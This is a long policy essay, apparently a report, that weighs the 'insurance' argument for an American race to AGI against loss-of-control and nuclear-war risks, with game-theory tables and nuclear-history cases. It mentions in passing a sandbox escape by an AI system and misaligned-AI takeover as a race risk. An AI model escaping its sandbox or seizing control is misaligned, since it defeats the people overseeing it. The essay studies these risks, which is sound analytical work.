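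Someone also has to assign the AI systems to safety work. OpenAI once committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a team trying to build an automated alignment researcher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI did not keep this commitment. It disbanded the team in 2024. OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August 2026, which shows that a company can change course, but it did so after a serious incident.

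### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the United States to have a lead partly so that it can slow down. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). A developer that is far enough ahead can stop to work on safety without falling behind or needing anyone else's agreement.

Racing could be safer if the leading country used its lead for safety research. Suppose two countries would each need 24 months to reach the level at which AI becomes hard to control. If neither speeds up, both have 24 months for safety research, nearly all of it with weaker models. If one doubles its pace, it reaches that level after 12 months and can then wait 12 months for the other to catch up. It still has 24 months for safety research, but it spends half of them with the models that matter most. On these assumptions, c could be negative.

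The advantage disappears if the rival speeds up as well. If the rival now arrives after 15 months, the leader has 15 months in total and only three at the critical level. Carlsmith also points out that a lead gives its holder only as much time as the lead lasts, which might not be much if everyone is racing, even if they all plan to use that time for safety. If a rival steals the leading model, the leader could have no time at all.

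The current lead of about three months in public models would not allow much safety work, because safety measures can quickly use up that much time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If that overhead applied to all of a company's work, and progress depended only on computing power, a year's progress would take more than 14 months. This one precaution would then use up most of a three-month lead each year. The actual delay could be much shorter, because a company need not monitor everything and progress also depends on ideas.

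The leader also has to be willing to stop. If AI is speeding up AI research, each month of waiting means giving up more progress than the last. A government that races because it believes small leads are decisive has a strong reason to use its lead to get further ahead. It may plan to stop later, but its reason for racing will still apply then.

A country with a lead of a year or two and good protection against theft could plausibly use the time to make its AI safer. This is much less plausible if the lead is only a few months and a rival is responding to the country's pace.

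### A less careful rival

Racing could also reduce the risk of losing control if a less careful country would otherwise win. In an example with invented figures, Carlsmith puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither of you rushes.

With these figures, going first lowers the risk by 10 points if the rival is certain to rush, but raises it by 40 points if the rival would have waited. Let x be the chance that the rival rushes when your country does not. The risk if your country holds back is then

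60x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 50x

This equals 50 when x is 0.8, so even assuming your country is sure to win, racing reduces the risk of extinction only if the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to rush anyway.

The result depends heavily on how much more careful your country is than its rival. If the rival's AI would also carry a 50 per cent risk, racing never lowers the chance of extinction, however likely the rival is to rush. A hurried project may also be more dangerous than the careful one people imagine when they compare themselves with a rival. If racing raised your own risk from 50 to 60 per cent, arriving first would not make you safer.

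Little of the evidence shows whether an American project would be more careful than a Chinese one. Brundage's examples of corner-cutting come from American companies, and so do the sandbox escape and the cancelled release. They show both carelessness and restraint in the United States, but there are no Chinese figures to compare them with. Each country also tends to trust its own engineers more than its rival's. An American government should therefore be wary of counting on a large difference in safety when it estimates c.

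### Why total risk is the wrong number

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in September 2026 that the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade is above 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*. He judged that current models pose a low risk, but he is concerned about the systems that companies may build over the next few years.

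His 10 per cent is an estimate of total risk across futures with and without a race, so we can't work out from it how much risk racing adds. It also leaves out cases in which people survive but permanently lose control, and it may include extinction caused by people who misuse AI.

In the earlier example, researchers have 12 months with racing and 24 without it. Two experts might agree that a race carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control but disagree about how long the work would take. One thinks the problem is probably easy but has a 9 per cent chance of needing more than 24 months, so slowing down would lower the risk by only 1 percentage point, and c is 1. The other thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the work would take that long, so slowing down would lower the risk by 9 points. Leaving aside the risk of war, if racing is worthwhile only when it adds less than 2 points,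 the first expert could support it and the second could not.

A low estimate of the total risk is still useful because it limits how much risk racing could add. If the chance of losing control in a race is only 1 per cent, racing adds at most 1 percentage point. A high estimate does not show that racing adds much risk, because most of the danger might remain at any pace.

It would be more useful to know how fast the risk falls with each extra year of work. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Bostrom of how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. In that analysis, some delay can be worthwhile even if the initial risk is 99 per cent, because the rate at which waiting reduces the risk matters more than the level. Carlsmith calculates that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points a year, when weighed against other threats to civilisation,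 or about 1 percentage point a year, when weighed against the ordinary deaths that superintelligence might prevent. He thinks reductions of this size would be quite easy to achieve for at least the first few years.

If racing brought dangerous AI two years sooner, and each extra year would have lowered the risk by 1 point, c would be 2 points. That would use up the allowance in the example with p at 0.1. If each year would have lowered the risk by only 0.1 points, c would be 0.2 points. Carlsmith's view that larger reductions are achievable is an informed judgement, not a measurement, and he assumes that people would use the extra time well.

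Researchers could estimate c better by asking experts how likely a loss of control is if governments race and how likely it is if they don't. The insurance argument depends on the difference between the two estimates, although that difference would still rest on guesses about systems that nobody has built.

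## How a rival responds, and the added risk of war

Chinese leaders can make the insurance argument too. They cannot be sure that their nuclear forces would survive an American lead in AGI, and they have more reason to worry than Americans do. If either country races to insure itself, the other will feel less safe and have a stronger reason to race, a pattern political scientists call a security dilemma.

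China's response affects two terms in the insurance calculation. If China speeds up its own work on AGI, that lowers r, the protection that racing gives. China may also become frightened and attack, or handle its nuclear weapons less carefully, which raises w, the added chance of nuclear war.

### Four versions of the game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the game that supporters of racing have in mind. Each country scores 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 2 each when they could have had 3.

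They then change the scores one step at a time. First they lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because a race makes five kinds of catastrophe more likely: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Aligning AI would by itself remove only the first. Lowering the score does not change either country's best choice, because 1 is still better than 0.

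Next they lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, since the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, which gives the scores discussed earlier. Finally, they raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that were not racing could agree on safety rules and work on the risks together. The result is a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe.

The tables leave out how one side's racing affects the other's choice. To add it, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival races if your country holds back. The last column shows how high your racing would have to raise that chance for restraint to have the better average score.

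| Version | Neither races | You race alone | You hold back alone | Both race | Restraint is better if your racing makes the rival's chance of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What racers assume | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | more than 95% |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | more than 63% |
| A lead is also less decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | more than 45% |
| Restraint also brings cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | anything at all |

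In the first version, holding back scores 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average. Racing scores 4 − 2q, where q is the chance that the rival races too, and this falls below 2.1 only when q is above 0.95. So someone who accepts the racers' scores should hold back only if the rival is almost certain to race in response. In the third version, a much weaker reaction from the rival is enough to make holding back the better choice.

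These percentages are only as reliable as the scores. The final change is the most open to challenge, because it credits restraint with the benefits of cooperation the two countries have not yet achieved. The third version suits readers who doubt that the two countries could agree on anything.

The tables also give both countries the same scores, although American nuclear forces are probably harder to defeat than Chinese ones. If the United States would probably keep its independence after losing the race, its score for holding back alone should be above 0. Raising that score to 1 in the third version makes racing and restraint equally good when the rival's choice is fixed, and any provocation then makes restraint better. There is less reason to raise China's score, so China may want to race in circumstances where the United States would do better to hold back.

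Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a rival to react strongly to racing, partly because a country that sees another race may wrongly conclude that mutual restraint was never possible. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how strongly China would react.

### Is China racing?

If the United States races to AGI, it could start the contest it wants to win, unless the Chinese government is already racing as fast as it can. In that case, American racing cannot provoke it much further.

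In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found it far from clear that the United States and China were racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that favour competition. The American government has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

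Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret intentions, and Chinese policy may be changing. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes finds a "messy and still-developing mix" of approaches in China. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and it might never do so. Chan, who told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, said they want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology.

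RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, by contrast, states that leading companies in both countries are racing to achieve AGI and that both governments have made AI leadership a strategic imperative. Much of this is compatible with what Stokes and Chan report. A company can race for AGI while its government cares more about putting AI into factories and hospitals, and a government can want to lead in AI without sacrificing caution to get AGI first. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that panellists at a January 2026 workshop likewise warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

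On balance, the evidence suggests that China's government is not yet racing, though it could begin quickly and its companies would give it a good start. This weakens the case for racing, because the United States has less to insure against and more to lose by provoking China. China might still race even if the United States held back, because AGI could become a priority in Beijing for reasons unrelated to American policy.

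### Attacks on AI projects

A country that expects to lose the race might try to stop it by force. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND lists possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, datacentres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build or fund them. Possible methods include missile strikes, hacking, sabotage and assassination.

Such an attack would also be insurance, by the same logic as racing. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 10 per cent chance that a large American lead would defeat their nuclear forces, and think that attacking American datacentres would cut the chance of such a lead from 60 per cent to 30. The attack would then lower their estimate of the risk of domination by 3 percentage points. If they consider domination and nuclear war equally bad, they should attack if doing so adds less than 3 points to the risk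 of nuclear war. If they put the chance that their forces would fail at 50 per cent, they should accept up to 15 points of added risk.

This calculation depends only on what the leaders believe. Even if their submarines were perfectly safe, they would have a reason to attack if they feared that a rival was about to become capable of a disarming strike, and that fear could start a war. Mueller's main point is that the true effects of AGI matter less for deterrence and stability than the effects decision-makers expect.

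A series of exercises gives some support to the idea that beliefs drive policy. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. However, an aggressive response need not be an attack, and people in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences.

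Mueller's point is a problem for people who make the insurance argument in public. To win support for racing, they have to persuade Americans that AGI might defeat nuclear deterrence. Chinese officials can read the same arguments and may conclude that the United States hopes to disarm them. Evidence that a disarming strike is very hard lowers p at once, but it lowers w only if Chinese officials believe it.

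In his chapter of the same volume, Miles Brundage adds that governments might have little time to correct a mistaken fear. The United States and the Soviet Union took many years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, along with the talks and safeguards that made their rivalry somewhat stable. AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

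There are good reasons to doubt that a rival would start a preventive war over AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, which policymakers are likely to dismiss as science fiction. Drawing on work by two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their answer as saying that the race could make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Disbelief therefore protects against this kind of war, but it may not last, because evidence such as METR's finding that AI is speeding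 up AI research will make superintelligence harder to dismiss.

Even a rival that believed the claims about AGI might find it impractical to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay that criticises a proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case spying would be more useful to it than attacking.

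These objections are convincing against a large attack, which would also risk nuclear retaliation, but less so against a small one. A hacked datacentre or a fire at a power station might slow a project by months, and the victim might never prove who was responsible. Mueller expects some limited or ambiguous attacks to carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though neither side could be certain which ones. He also warns that small wars can escalate.

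So the most plausible route to nuclear war here is a limited attack that escalates. If racing added 20 percentage points to the chance of a limited attack, and 2 per cent of such attacks led to nuclear war, then w, the added risk of nuclear war, would be 0.4 points. That is small, but it is also the most added risk that racing could justify in the earlier example, where p was 0.02 for American forces.

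Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if one country could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. They compare this with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

### Protecting the deterrent at the cost of accidents

A country that fears for its nuclear forces can make them harder to disarm instead of attacking. Some of the quickest ways to do so also make it more likely that somebody will launch by mistake.

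One response is to launch on warning, which saves land-based missiles from destruction but leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported a nuclear attack on numerous occasions. Leaders did not launch, but they might be less willing to wait if they believed that AI had made a disarming strike possible. To illustrate, if there were one serious false alarm every five years and a one-in-a-thousand chance that leaders would act on it, the risk of a mistaken launch over 20 years would be about 0.4 per cent. If fear raised the chance to one in a hundred, the risk would be about 4 per cent.

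A government can also send its mobile launchers out of their bases and keep them moving. This gives an attacker more places to search, but it also puts more crews on the road with nuclear weapons, where commanders may find it harder to supervise them. The risk grows further if those crews can fire without an order from the capital.

Goldstein and Salib think fear of AGI could push governments to let more people order a nuclear launch. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can do so. If swarms of AI-guided drones could assassinate presidents, the government might share that authority. This would make a decapitating attack pointless, but every additional person could misread a situation or act without permission. If 50 commanders each had a one-in-100,000 chance per year of launching wrongly, the chance of at least one such launch over 20 years would be about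 1 per cent.

More countries might also build "dead hand" systems like the Soviet Union's Perimeter. Goldstein and Salib imagine one that launches a country's weapons automatically unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals to stop it. They then imagine a weak state that hides a stockpile of weapons in a remote place and threatens to set them all off at once. Enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter, so the threat would work without missiles that an enemy could intercept. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, although several countries have promised to keep humans in charge.

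Fearon's other example of a risky countermeasure is that a country that feared interference with its missiles' communications could program their targets in advance and cut off contact after launch, leaving no one able to correct a mistake. He worries less about a planned first strike than about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Even a modest increase in the chance that a first strike would succeed would make that fear more reasonable.

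Some countermeasures are much safer than others. Better decoys, quieter submarines and more thorough isolation of command networks protect a country's ability to retaliate without making a launch more likely. But a new class of submarines takes many years to build, while a government can loosen its rules on launch authority in a day. A country that expected slow progress in AI could choose the safer measures, but one that feared a sudden breakthrough might feel it had no time for them. Racing therefore adds to the danger partly by pushing governments toward measures that are faster but riskier.

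Goldstein and Salib draw on these dangers to argue that if AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve it, and the world will be in danger regardless of who wins the race. A supporter of racing can fairly reply that it still matters a great deal who wins. But winning would not protect a country from its rivals' accidents. If a frightened China put its missiles on a hair trigger, a false alarm could lead it to destroy American cities, however far ahead American AI was.

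They also expect a country with AGI to fight more proxy wars, because it could win them without threatening a nuclear power's survival. These wars might kill many people without raising the chance of nuclear war much. They would not count towards w as defined here, so a full account of the harms of racing would have to include them.

### Taiwan

Several of these dangers could combine in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would add to the existing tension and make a crisis more likely to turn into war.

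Taiwan also weakens one objection to preventive attack. China would struggle to destroy hundreds of targets in the United States, but it could cut off much of America's future chip supply without striking American territory, by blockading Taiwan or damaging a small number of factories there. Existing datacentres would keep running, so this would do little to stop a project months from success, but it could greatly slow one that needed several more years of chips.

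The export controls that Amodei recommends could make the problem worse. If Chinese companies can buy Taiwan's best chips, a blockade that stops the factories deprives China of them too. If American policy has already cut China off, a blockade hurts China less and the United States more. The controls therefore remove one reason for restraint, but that probably isn't enough to make China invade, since war would still be ruinous and China's reasons for wanting Taiwan are much older than AI.

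Once fighting began, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, even if AI had played no part in starting the war. Each side would also have to wonder whether the other's AI had found its submarines or broken into its command network. Fearon worries about this kind of mutual fear.

### Could a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race to AGI could reduce the risk of war by shortening the period before AGI arrives. In her chapter of the volume she wrote with Brundage and others, she says this period is the most dangerous because nobody knows how far rivals have got or what they intend, and states that cannot tell whether a new capability is defensive tend to assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea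 and Cuba.

She also expects AGI to help governments understand one another. It could trace the effects of economic sanctions or estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade. If several governments used compatible simulations, they might at least agree on which moves were most likely to lead to war.

If Kreps's argument is right, w is negative. Suppose that without racing, the period of uncertainty would last 20 years and carry a 0.2 per cent risk of nuclear war each year, or about 4 per cent in total. If racing halves the period and leaves the yearly risk unchanged, the total falls to about 2 per cent. If racing also doubles the yearly risk, the total stays at about 4 per cent, and if it triples the yearly risk, the total rises to about 6 per cent. Her argument therefore holds only if racing shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

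The possible benefit is also smaller if AGI is close. Kreps assumed in 2025 that it was 15 to 30 years away. If it is three years away, the total risk over that period is only 0.6 per cent at the same yearly rate, and racing cannot reduce the risk by more than that.

Openness is harder to secure. Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can see enough of one another's progress through published tests, computing power in use and disclosures about models. She admits that an open state may be at a disadvantage against a secretive rival, and that China might see value in secrecy. Racing makes openness even harder to secure, because a country that thinks a small lead could be decisive has good reason to hide the size of its lead. Even without a full race between governments, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers.

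Finally, the arrival of AGI has to bring clarity, and her own historical example suggests that it might not. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis came later, when both sides had the bomb. The situation after AGI could be even less clear if AGI started an intelligence explosion, because governments would have to guess how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Mueller also doubts that AGI would be good at predicting decisions to go to war, because many factors affect them and there are few historical cases to learn from.

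Kreps is right that a long period of secret, uneven progress would be dangerous. Her strongest argument is for openness, which governments could pursue without racing. But her case needs a race that is both fast and transparent, which is the hardest kind to sustain between rivals who each believe they could lose their independence by coming second.

### What racing itself adds

Many of these dangers would exist even if neither government raced. China would still want Taiwan, companies would still improve AI for profit, and armed forces would still use it to analyse satellite images and hunt for submarines. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone can stop them, much as trading programs helped to crash the stock market for a few minutes in 2010. Militaries could create that danger with AI well short of AGI.

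Racing adds to these dangers mainly because its speed leaves less time to adapt nuclear forces safely, its secrecy gives each side less information about the other, and it frightens the rival by showing that its opponent considers AGI decisive. This fear could greatly increase the risk of a preventive attack even if racing hardly accelerated the technology, because the rival would decide whether to attack based on what it believes.

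As with loss of control, only the added risk of war counts. If the chance of nuclear war over the next 20 years were 5 per cent with a race and 4 per cent without one, w would be 1 percentage point. In the example with p at 0.1, this would take up half of the 2 points that racing can justify, leaving 1 point for the added risk of losing control. With p at 0.02, the same 1 point would be more than twice the limit.

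Nobody has a reliable estimate of either percentage. A preventive attack could also happen without an American race. If the United States held back and China raced ahead, American leaders would face the same fear that an American race would create in Beijing, and they might be tempted to attack. Some of the risk of a Chinese attack would then be replaced by the risk of an American one. CNAS recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

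## Earlier weapons programmes justified as insurance

American governments have acted on something like the insurance argument before. They built the atomic bomb in case Germany got it first, the hydrogen bomb in case the Soviet Union did, and missiles with several warheads partly in case Soviet defences could stop single-warhead missiles. Historians now know much of what the rival was doing in each case, so we can check how well founded the fears were and whether the programmes ended when the fears did.

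### The atomic bomb and Germany

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a few kilograms of separated uranium-235 might make a bomb. They had no evidence that Germany was building one, and in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* they wrote that quite possibly nobody there had yet seen the importance of separating uranium isotopes. But the relevant theory was all in print, and they called it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon (reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Seeing a Super-Bomb*). They argued that no shelter would protect people from it on a large scale, so the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They urged Britain to start production quickly, even if it did not intend to attack anyone with the bomb.

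The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1940. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission little more than a year earlier, and the German army had started a uranium project in 1939. But by 1942 the army had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and the research shrank to a modest effort on reactors. The Allies did not know this, and the American project grew to employ more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion.

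The Alsos mission, an American intelligence team that followed the Allied armies across Europe, found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that his colleagues had not even achieved a chain reaction. In the spring of 1945 the team reached the Germans' last experimental reactor, which had never worked, in a cave in southern Germany.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, treated the bomb strictly as insurance. He had stayed on, unhappily, because the Germans might find a shortcut to building one. According to his account in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up on a bomb long before, decided his presence was no longer justified, and resigned. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would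 fail.

The other scientists carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first atomic test. In August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which was not close to building one. By then the project had other purposes. Most of its leaders wanted to end the war with Japan quickly, and some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled in a 1985 essay that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

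During the war, the Soviet government learned of the Allied work through spies and started a small project of its own. After Hiroshima, Stalin made it a top priority. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. So the bomb that the United States built as insurance against Germany helped a different rival build its own, which became the reason for the next American programme.

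### The hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union

Within weeks of the Soviet test, some American scientists and officials were calling for a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion. Physicists expected it to release up to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb, but nobody yet knew how to make one. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wanted to try anyway. His *Letter to President Harry S Truman* called it unwise to renounce unilaterally any weapon that an enemy "can reasonably be expected to possess". The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it.

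The commission's scientific advisers disagreed. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but unanimously opposed building it. Six of the eight members who signed wanted an unqualified promise never to build it, because a weapon with no upper limit on its power might become "a weapon of genocide".

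The majority also answered the hedging argument. They wrote that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb, America's large stock of atomic bombs could retaliate with comparable effect. The committee's figures make the claim about retaliation more plausible. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would devastate only about 100 times the area, so a hundred atomic bombs could do similar damage. The committee also wanted to look into producing more fissile material, speed up work on smaller atomic weapons and go ahead with a planned small-scale fusion test.

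Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, published a reconstruction of the meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982. In his account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice". This was the right first question, but it covers only one part of the insurance calculation, whether the rival might get the weapon. Truman did not ask whether a Soviet hydrogen bomb would defeat the American deterrent, though his scientific advisers had tried to reassure him that it would not.

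Truman had formally told the Atomic Energy Commission only to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. In a report quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, his advisers warned that the government should consider whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" about building and using the weapon. By early March Truman had secretly ordered an all-out effort.

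The advocates knew very little about what the Soviet Union was doing, but they guessed correctly that it was working on a hydrogen bomb. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) finds that the United States had no information about the Soviet thermonuclear programme before August 1953. Soviet physicists had been studying fusion weapons since 1946, and by 1949 Andrei Sakharov had proposed a workable design. *The Race Accelerates* (Goncharov, 1996), which draws on closed Russian archives, reports that a Soviet committee discussed the work within four days of Truman's announcement. On 26 February the Soviet government ordered a one-megaton bomb, equal to a million tons of TNT.

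The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, had a yield of 400 kilotons. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) shows that it was a serious weapon that an aircraft could carry, with 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, though American experts often dismissed it as an inflated atomic bomb and a technical dead end. The United States had tested a device of more than 10 megatons nine months earlier, but it weighed about 80 tons and was no use in war. In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of the more advanced American type, which has almost no upper limit on its yield.

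Of the three cases, this one best supports hedging. The Soviet Union really was building the weapon in secret, and would almost certainly have continued if the United States had stopped. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and exploited it.

Holloway concludes from the same archives that the American programme also made the Soviet one more urgent. A month after the American test of November 1952, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, ordered his scientists to make every effort to finish their own bomb. An American test in March 1954 had a larger effect. Soviet designers had just abandoned one line of research and were making little progress on another. The test convinced them that an efficient design existed, and according to Goncharov they found it within about two months.

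### York's counterfactual

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York (1975), a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asks what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and gone ahead, then compares the real history with two alternatives.

In both alternatives the United States improves its atomic bombs but starts a large hydrogen bomb programme only after American scientists detect the Soviet test of August 1953 and recognise it as partly thermonuclear. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to a successful test. York thinks a later one would have taken as long or slightly less, because computers were better and basic research would have continued.

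| | First American test in the megaton range | First Soviet test in the megaton range |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the most probable alternative, the Soviet Union takes longer because it has no American explosions to learn from. In the worst plausible alternative, it takes no longer than it actually did, and the United States finishes at most five months behind. York argues that a gap of a few months would not have mattered, because a country usually needs several years to turn a prototype into a large number of weapons and the United States had more factories. He calls the belief that restraint would have led to disaster "almost surely wrong".

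Historians have since challenged part of York's account. York suggested that Soviet scientists might have learned something useful from the fallout of the 1952 test, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists went further, arguing that the debris may have revealed the essential secret of the design. Goncharov's evidence indicates that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from it. They had also begun looking for a two-stage bomb before the test. York may therefore have assumed too long a Soviet delay in his most probable alternative, though the effect of the 1954 test supports his broader point that American success spurred the Soviet scientists on. His worst case assumes no delay, so the dispute over fallout does not affect it.

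York's timetable for the United States is a weaker part of his argument. The American design depended on an idea that the physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had in 1951, and nobody could have planned when that idea would come. If the later programme had taken twice as long as the real one, the first American test would have come in early 1959, more than three years after the Soviet one. York's conclusion would then depend on the atomic bombs. By later estimates, the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union about 200. The American stockpile would also have included a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, slightly more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953. A Soviet leader with a few multi-megaton bombs still could not have stopped hundreds of American bombers from retaliating.

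Wellerstein and Geist's findings narrow that margin a little. Soviet engineers had a larger version of their first design, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons, ready to test by August 1955, and they shelved it only because a more advanced design was coming. So even without the advanced design, the Soviet Union could have exceeded the yield of the largest American atomic bomb. It would have had few such weapons, because each used a great deal of scarce material.

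Bundy accepts York's technical case but thinks it fails politically. He thinks no president could have survived the discovery that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb and the United States had chosen not to try. He believes Truman made the right decision given how his advisers presented the issue, but that they presented it badly. Two members of the General Advisory Committee, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, had suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the bomb. A country could not be sure its hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, and the equipment that had detected the 1949 Soviet test could also detect such an explosion. The two countries could therefore have agreed to a test ban that required no inspectors.

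A ban of this kind would have protected the United States better than unilateral restraint, since a violation would have been visible years before the Soviet Union had many bombs. Stalin might well have refused it, but Bundy found no sign that anyone in the government studied the idea or put it to Truman. In 1952 the presidential adviser Vannevar Bush tried to have the first test postponed to allow a last chance for an agreement, but the secretary of state would not disturb a programme so close to success.

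### Multiple warheads and Soviet missile defence

In the 1960s American planners began to worry that their nuclear deterrent itself might fail, which makes this case the closest to the argument for racing to AGI. Satellites showed the Soviet Union building missile interceptors around Moscow, and what might have been a much larger defensive system in the north-west, which analysts named after Tallinn. If such defences spread across the country, American missiles might no longer reach their targets.

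One solution was to put several warheads on each missile and send each warhead to a different target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. A defender who needs one interceptor per warhead has to buy three interceptors for every missile that carries three warheads.

The hedge was only part of the motive. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had limited the Minuteman force to 1,000 land-based missiles, and MIRVs let the air force attack more targets without exceeding his limit. Ted Greenwood's history *Making the MIRV* (1975) argues that the programme succeeded largely because it gave so many different groups something they wanted.

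The Soviet defences stayed small. By the late 1960s, most American intelligence agencies had concluded that the Tallinn system was for shooting down aircraft. The system around Moscow ended up with 64 launchers. In May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors, and two years later they cut the limit to 100. Even against 200 perfect interceptors, 800 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would have got through with a single warhead each, and submarines would have added hundreds more.

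The United States began installing missiles with three warheads in 1970 and continued after the treaty. By 1975 it had 550 of them. Officials now argued that MIRVs were insurance against Soviet cheating and made up for the larger number of missiles that a companion agreement allowed the Soviet Union to keep.

MIRVs also made striking first more advantageous. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, all in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys about 500 silos and has no missiles left, while the other country still has 500. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Each side now does better by firing first and knows that the other does too.

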